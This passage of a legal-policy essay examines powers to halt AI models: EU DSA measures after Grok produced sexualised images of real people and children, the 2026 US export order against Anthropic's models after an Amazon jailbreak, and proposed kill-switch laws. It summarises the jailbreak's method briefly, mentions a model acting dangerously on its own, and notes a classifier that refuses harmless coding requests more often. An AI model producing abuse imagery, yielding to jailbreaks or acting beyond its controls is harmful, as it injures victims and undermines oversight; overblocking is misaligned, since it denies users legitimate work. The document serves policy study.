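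Article 70 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is closer to a stop order, since it lets the Commission order interim measures if there is a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage "for the recipients of the service". The DSA also settles several points that the AI Act's interim measures leave open. An order must run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. A platform that disobeys faces a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover, according to the Council of the EU's text of the DSA.

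If all other measures fail, the Commission can ask a national regulator to seek a court order restricting access to the platform. It must first give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment, so the procedure is too slow for a fast-moving incident.

### The Grok image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people, including children, in photographs on request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that users generated and spread on X.

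The Commission condemned the images in early January and, on January 8, ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*). On January 14, a spokesperson said the Commission would assess the changes X had promised before using its "full enforcement toolbox" (Reuters, *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says*, 2026). By the next day, X had announced that it would block all users from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing (Euronews, *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026).

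The formal investigation, which opened on January 26, covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission warned that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, more than ten months after it opened.

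The Commission appears not to have used Article 36 or Article 70 in this case or against any other AI service. It must publish decisions under both articles, so a secret order is unlikely. The threat of interim measures may have contributed to X's restrictions, which may then have made the measures unnecessary.

The wording of Article 70 would also have caused difficulties. The Commission can order interim measures only within proceedings, and it opened proceedings about Grok eleven days after X had announced its restrictions. It could perhaps have relied on an investigation of X open since 2023, though X would have disputed that. The damage must also threaten "recipients", people who use the service, and a child whose photograph a stranger uploads may never have used X. The Commission could argue that X's users were harmed by seeing the images, but that leaves out the main victims. Article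 36 fits even less well, because these images would be hard to describe as a threat to public security or public health.

In June 2026, the European Commission used competition law to impose interim measures that restored access to AI services rather than restricting it. The order, announced in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), required Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp. It came six months after the investigation began.

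### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. On both flights, software called MCAS automatically and repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own MAX aircraft on the day of the second crash. China's regulator was the first major authority to act.

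| Regulator | Grounding | Days after the second crash | Approval to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | 1 | December 2, 2021 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | 2 | January 27, 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | 3 | January 20, 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | 3 | November 18, 2020 |

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may issue an order at once, without notice, if it finds an air safety emergency that requires immediate action. The European regulator can ground an aircraft type if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of that type. Neither regulator has to show that the manufacturer broke a rule.

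The regulators drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. China and Europe treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as enough reason to ground it. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, said on March 12 that it had no basis for a grounding. It changed its position a day later, after evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data suggested that the second flight had behaved like the first.

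The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, but months had passed since the first. It had responded to the first crash in November 2018 by telling airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The following month, it estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

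The US grounding had no end date and lasted 20 months. To return the aircraft to service, airlines had to install software that compared two sensors and could no longer override the pilots repeatedly. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, make a check flight with each aircraft and retrain pilots in a simulator. Other regulators did their own reviews, and Europe took two months longer than the FAA to approve the aircraft.

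### Using these powers on a frontier model

A regulator could stop a model that runs on its developer's own servers at least as fast as these authorities acted. One official signed the ChatGPT order, and OpenAI carried it out by blocking access from one country. But a dangerous capability may be known only to the developer, unlike a crash, a reported data breach or thousands of images on a public website, which anyone can see.

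The regulator also needs a law that covers the danger. Suppose the Garante learned that a chatbot could help people break into hospital networks. It could order a halt only by finding a fault in how the developer handled personal data. The developer could then correct its privacy notices and ask to go back online with the hacking ability untouched. If the Garante refused, the developer could argue in court that the Garante was using a privacy power for another purpose, and would have a good case. Aviation regulators avoid this problem because their power to ground an aircraft depends on whether it is safe.

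Time limits are harder to transfer. Three months would have been far too short for the 737 MAX grounding, but a grounding with no end date would give an AI regulator little reason to hurry. The renewable period in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act seems the best model of the three, if the regulator must produce current evidence at each renewal.

Before an aircraft type enters service, a regulator approves its design against detailed standards, so after a grounding everyone knows which standards the repaired aircraft has to meet. Certification did not catch the fault in MCAS, but it gave Boeing and the regulators a way to agree on when the fault was fixed. No authority certifies frontier AI models in this way. Officials who suspended one would have to decide what counts as safe while its customers waited, and they might settle for conditions that are easy to check, such as a new form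 or warning.

A regulator that stops an AI model would also have to define which model its order covers. The FAA could identify the aircraft it was grounding by naming two versions of the 737 MAX. An AI developer can retrain a model in days and release it under a new name, so an order would have to specify how much a model must change before it counts as a different one.

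## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

The United States does not certify frontier models, and in June 2026 it had no statute written for stopping one. When officials decided that two new Anthropic models were dangerous, they used export control law, which they had previously applied to AI mostly by limiting chip sales to China. Their order was the first to take a frontier model offline worldwide. It took effect within hours, and both models were back online after nineteen days. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal.

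### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

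Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Gizmodo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Late that evening, it disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models online.

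The order worked about as fast as a stop order can, but Commerce relied on Anthropic to carry it out. The letter created a licence requirement backed by penalties, and a less cooperative company could have kept the models running while its lawyers contested the order.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

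Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement that night. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

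These accounts may describe the same finding. In a later post, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which is closer to what Sacks described. But it also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If so, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

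The government's best defence is probably that officials could not know on June 12 how far the method would extend. A method that works on an easy task sometimes works on a hard one, and Anthropic says the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. This would justify a pause of a few days while someone checked, but it is a weaker reason for a pause of nineteen days.

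The dispute also shows why the severity of a jailbreak matters. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would stop every release. The AI industry had no agreed scale for rating a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

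### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS normally imposes a new licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can bypass that process by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issues a public rule. A letter covering every foreign national, however,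 was unprecedented.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The regulations treat it as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an American company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office has, under these rules, exported them to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

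Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. One example the statute gives of an interim control is informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress expected some letters of this kind. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is part of the regulations and lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

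The second provision is a poor match for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named no military-intelligence use that the models enabled, and that it applied to people from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is more favorable to Commerce, because the models' reported hacking abilities make it plausible that foreign intelligence services would want them. But Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreign persons.

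The provision might have fitted Mythos 5 better than Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That is a diversion risk, which export lawyers deal with routinely, and it is unrelated to the jailbreak.

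The order had no end date and, according to Cyber Security News, would remain in force until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Anthropic could apply for licences, but the application process was designed for individual shipments and was of little use to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving American users, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, so filtering by location would have let in a French student in Boston and blocked an American in Paris. Even an American business customer may employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic would have had to screen them too.

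Guessing was dangerous because a wilful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. With ninety minutes to decide, any careful lawyer would have advised switching the models off for everyone. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic by making the harm from the order visible. Perhaps it did, but it is hard to see what narrower response was available that evening.

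The ban was also poorly suited to the danger that prompted it. An American criminal could use a jailbreak just as a foreign criminal could, but the order would have let Anthropic keep serving the American. It also cut off Anthropic's own foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein notes that such a control could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Commerce had narrower options. It could have limited the letter to the countries named in § 744.22, or given Anthropic a few days to start checking identities. Mayer Brown also suggests a published control based on technical thresholds, using the regulations' holding category for items not yet on the main list. Such a control would have applied to every developer with a comparable model, but it would have taken longer to write.

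### Is using a model through an API an export?

The order's legality depends mostly on what legally happens when someone abroad types a prompt and receives an answer. Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible and examines what the government could be controlling.

The model weights are the clearest candidate for control, since they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect almost nobody except foreign employees who can access them inside Anthropic.

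Outputs are a better basis for restricting users. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a foreign user gets instructions for building controlled hacking software from a model, those instructions could arguably meet that definition, and the company has plainly released them to the user. Just Security has noted more generally that a foreign adversary can obtain controlled information from a public model without getting its weights. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

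The case against Commerce is strong on the remaining issue, access to the running model. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the agency's website. The Harvard essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

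Commerce would probably reply that users could copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so it would find the risk awkward to deny. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, giving someone access to a chatbot is not a release just because they might train a copy from its answers.

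The government could also argue more broadly that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to control. Loveless sets out this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. It is persuasive as a description of the law's purpose, but it doesn't explain why BIS told industry something different for more than a decade.

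Commerce would face a further problem if it argued that using Fable 5 releases the technology inside it. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, the regulations do not apply to published technology or software. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public on June 9, so under Commerce's theory the company had arguably published that technology three days before the letter. Commerce could answer that Anthropic's terms of use restrict what people may do with the model, which makes it less than fully public. The publication argument would not apply to Mythos 5, which had only a small group of users.

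A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Courts tend to give such evidence limited weight, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Still, given the bill and the advisory opinions together, the access theory seems more likely than not to fail. A narrower letter about dangerous outputs would have had a better chance.

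### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other statutes.

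The case was difficult from the start because ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

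Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to order, although they make exceptions for government acts that are likely to recur and end too quickly to be litigated. Legion could argue that its case qualifies, but the court does not appear to have ruled on anything. An emergency order that lasts less than three weeks can easily escape review, and the official who signed it decides how long it lasts.

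### Who took part in the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters.

Of the letter's two legal grounds, this answer is easier to defend for § 744.22(b), which lets BIS act alone. Section 4817 applies to emerging technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Unless that process had already covered models like these, Commerce was imposing an interim control on a technology the government had not properly identified. A court could still uphold the letter on § 744.22(b) alone.

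Kessler would not say whether Jassy had contacted the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests frontier models. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but Commerce has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

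In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions. They wanted to know the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what criteria would determine when access could return. They requested answers by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, and Kessler's testimony covered only a few of these points.

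The most important question in judging the order is whether Anthropic refused a chance to fix the problem voluntarily. If Sacks is right that it did, the government had tried a milder measure first. If officials gave only a vague verbal warning, the company had little chance to comply. Either version would leave written records, and Commerce could show which is true without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

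### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the two sides then negotiated daily. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies. The change also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5.

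Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first. This makes sense under export law, because the Commerce Department could identify everyone who would use Mythos 5 and assess the risk that each would pass it on, which it could not do for a consumer product.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

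The classifier dealt directly with the reported problem. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and much of it may be sensible. But these terms have little to do with one jailbreak, and Anthropic negotiated them while its two best models were subject to an order with no end date and no published criteria for lifting it.

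Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government and ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street, a free-market think tank, called the June 12 directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. Kessler seemed to confirm in July that the directive and the executive order were connected, telling the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it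 covered.

### Would another statute have fitted better?

The most obvious alternative is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

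IEEPA covers services more clearly than export law does. The Harvard essay notes that American sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. A foreign customer's subscription to Fable 5 could plausibly count as property in which a foreigner has an interest, in which case nobody would have to decide whether a prompt is an export. However, IEEPA would require a threat with a foreign source. A hostile intelligence service using the model would qualify, but a flaw that Amazon's researchers found in an American product would not by itself.

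IEEPA also has an exemption that could defeat such an order. The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption to block the Trump administration's first attempt to ban TikTok. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so they look more like informational materials than a video app does. The exemption leaves out some material that other export and espionage laws control. That exclusion might cover a working cyber weapon but not an essay or a recipe.

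The Harvard essay treats the exemption as a limit that export regulations lack. That is true of most export regulations, but § 4817 bars Commerce from using that section to control technology described in the same IEEPA exceptions. Lutnick's letter therefore did not entirely avoid this limit, and Legion raised the informational-materials argument in its complaint.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. § 606, is older and much blunter. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war, the government may close "any facility or station for wire communication" or take control of it, with compensation for the owners. A separate clause on radio stations also applies in disasters and other national emergencies. Congress added the wire clause in 1942 with telephone and telegraph networks in mind, and lawyers have argued for years about whether it covers the internet.

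The clause fits AI models badly. A data centre uses communication lines, but its main function is computation, and a court might well refuse to call it a station for wire communication. Even if the court agreed, the president would have to proclaim a threat of war over a jailbreak. Closing the facility could also take down every other service that runs there. The power might make sense if a hostile state were using a model to attack the country during a real military crisis. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, it would also expire no later than six months after the war or threat ended.

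None of these statutes lets the government stop a model simply because it is unsafe. The Defense Production Act doesn't either, and is more useful for obtaining records. Export law was probably the least bad choice for an official who wanted the models offline that evening, because it required no emergency declaration or court approval.

### Free speech

Any order against a language model may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source and on companies' right to editorial control, which Bartholdi extends to the choice of training data and guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disagrees in part. It argues that a model's outputs are not really communications from one human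 to another, but accepts that some AI laws could violate the amendment. Another Lawfare essay calls language models a form of "pure speech" that deserves the strongest protection.

A separate issue is whether the First Amendment protects the distribution of model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers also use source code to explain ideas to each other. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the point unsettled and recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licensing system regardless.

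Vagle's advice seems right in light of *Bernstein*, a 1999 case in which a federal appeals court held that the government could not require an export licence for publishing encryption source code. The court objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked deadlines and proper court review. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. But the letter to Anthropic had the same defects. It set no standard for granting a licence, set no time limit and provided no way to seek court review.

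The government would answer that it was restricting what Fable 5 can do, not what it can express, and that helping someone break into a computer is conduct. Courts are usually more lenient with restrictions on conduct, especially where national security is involved. That argument works well for a control on hacking assistance, but less well for an order that also cut millions of people off from help with homework and contracts. The new classifier also suggests that a narrower remedy was feasible within weeks. The government could add, correctly, that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but a judge might consider the order's foreseeable effect.

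A court challenge also needs a plaintiff. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball asking who outside the labs would have standing to sue. Customers such as Legion are one possibility. The labs have more at stake, but they also need the government's goodwill for their next release.

### The same letter in other incidents

An export letter applies only where there is a foreign recipient, which limits its use in other emergencies. It could not have halted OpenAI's test in July, because the danger came from the model's own actions and American staff could legally have kept running the model. A letter might have made things worse by locking foreign engineers out of the system while their colleagues tried to contain it.

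The letter would come too late for a model whose weights are already public, and the regulations exclude published software anyway. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions.

The letter would have a much stronger legal basis if a developer were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Foreigners would receive the technology itself, so the government would not have to argue that a prompt is an export. BIS could send the letter in an afternoon, before anyone downloaded the weights. However, the developer would probably have a better free-speech argument than Anthropic did, because the government would be stopping a publication.

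## Shutdown powers proposed in the United States and Britain

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed stop orders designed for AI, so that officials would not have to stretch export law as they did in June. None had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the bill's coverage depends largely on two thresholds: more than $100 million in computing power to develop the system, at current cloud prices, and at least $500 million in revenue from it for the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

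The revenue test is based on past revenue, so the bill doesn't cover a developer that sold nothing last year, however dangerous its new model is. As computing prices fall, the same training run will cost less and may drop below the computing test's $100 million threshold. It is also unclear whether that figure includes failed experiments or only the final run.

The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. It could use these updates to close such gaps, or to extend the law to many more companies without new legislation.

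A company can also qualify by running a product that contains someone else's model. A large software firm that builds on Claude might therefore have to maintain an off switch separate from Anthropic's.

### The required off switch

Homeland Security would write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
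- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The department must also consider milder measures, including moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This could matter a great deal to a hospital or bank that depends on the model.

None of the four abilities clearly covers training. The department could argue that an order to shut down a system includes any training under way, but a developer could reply that a half-trained model is not yet a system.

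Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, the event that allows an emergency order. Like the deadline in California's reporting law, this is too slow for an emergency, so the department would usually have to learn of the incident some other way.

### From the order to the courts

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the order may require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system generates as it runs), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

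Perez found that existing AI rules rarely specify what to preserve during a stop, but the bill would. A developer that deleted a misbehaving model would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. But a preserved model can still be stolen or restarted, and the bill requires no extra security for it.

The appeal process is quick and favours the government. Suppose the Secretary had issued such an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, when Commerce's letter reached Anthropic. The company would have had until Sunday evening to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would have stayed off in the meantime. If the company had filed at the deadline, the Secretary would have had until the following Friday to answer. No reply by then would have counted as a refusal, so the department could not have delayed a challenge by never answering.

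The company could also have petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. until August 11. This is a better route than Anthropic had in June, because export decisions are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act and the bill contains no such exemption. The court could presumably review whether the evidence supported the order, and suspend it in the meantime. The bill gives this right only to the company that receives the order. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would need another legal basis to sue.

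The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting the model. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but has no deadline for doing so.

### What $20 million a day means to a large developer

A company that disobeys an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as failing to maintain the off switch, the maximum is $2 million a day.

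A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine equals about three and a half hours of revenue. If all of that revenue comes from the model subject to the order, and half of it goes to running the model, obeying would cost the company about $68 million a day, more than three times the fine. If running the model still uses half the revenue it brings in, obeying is cheaper than paying the fine only when the model accounts for less than about 29 percent of the company's revenue.

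The smallest covered company, with $500 million in annual revenue, earns about $1.4 million a day, and each day of disobedience could cost it about 15 days of revenue. The Secretary must consider good faith, culpability and past violations when setting a fine, but the bill does not list the company's size as a factor.

Unlike the EU AI Act's fines, these penalties have no overall cap. The EU maximum of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion for the larger developer, and the American penalties would exceed that after 75 days. But Homeland Security could impose them only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so the company would pay nothing in the first days of a crisis. A penalty set as a share of daily revenue would treat companies of different sizes more evenly, but it would have to exceed 50 percent to make disobedience unprofitable in the example above.

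The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue. A court order would put much more pressure on the company, because defying it would be contempt of court. The bill has no criminal penalties. Export law does, and the threat of prison probably did more than any fine to get Fable 5 offline within hours.

The bill also has a grace period that could undermine an emergency order. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty log, but it also applies to emergency orders. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch.

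### Blocking powers in other American proposals

Three broader proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Two further proposals come from Anthropic. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

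| Proposal | Blocking power | Other features | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | An advanced model would need approval before release | Evaluations by the new regulator | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; most measures start after 18 months | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
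| Anthropic's draft | The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some state laws, in wording Anthropic has promised to rewrite | Circulated privately, then leaked |
| Amodei's outline | The government could block risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Outline only |

The proposals differ most in what happens while officials are still deciding. The MONITOR Act keeps an advanced model off the market until it is approved, so delay hurts the developer. Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until a judge is persuaded, which leaves the public exposed for longer if the danger is real. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and hear the company's objections afterwards.

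Going to court can be quick because American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but proving an imminent catastrophe is much harder. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the jailbreak that led to the June order would almost certainly not have met this standard. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have met it either, because it was over before anyone knew whose models were responsible. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, because it lost its two best models for nineteen days without such approval.

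Approval before release has a different weakness, which is that testing can miss flaws. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic's testing had evidently missed, and a government evaluation might have missed it too. A regulator would also need to be able to withdraw approval quickly. The approval requirement would probably not have applied to the unreleased research model in the July incident.

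Amodei's proposed power over training could stop a model earlier than the other powers could, before the model is finished. Officials would have to predict what a model will be able to do, which is harder than testing one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, still called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

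The FRONTIER Act would give its regulator no binding federal standards for judging whether a model is dangerous. This would let officials respond to new kinds of danger, but would probably also make their decisions easier to contest. The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two bills, but most of it would not take effect until July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described the Kill Switch Act as in its "very early stages" around September, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

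### Britain's "last-resort" powers

Britain's main proposal is NC12, Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting the computer networks behind essential services. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs supported it, including a former Conservative science minister.

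NC12 would let ministers write regulations giving themselves the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system it runs. The power would not exist until ministers made those regulations. Data centres would then have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown.

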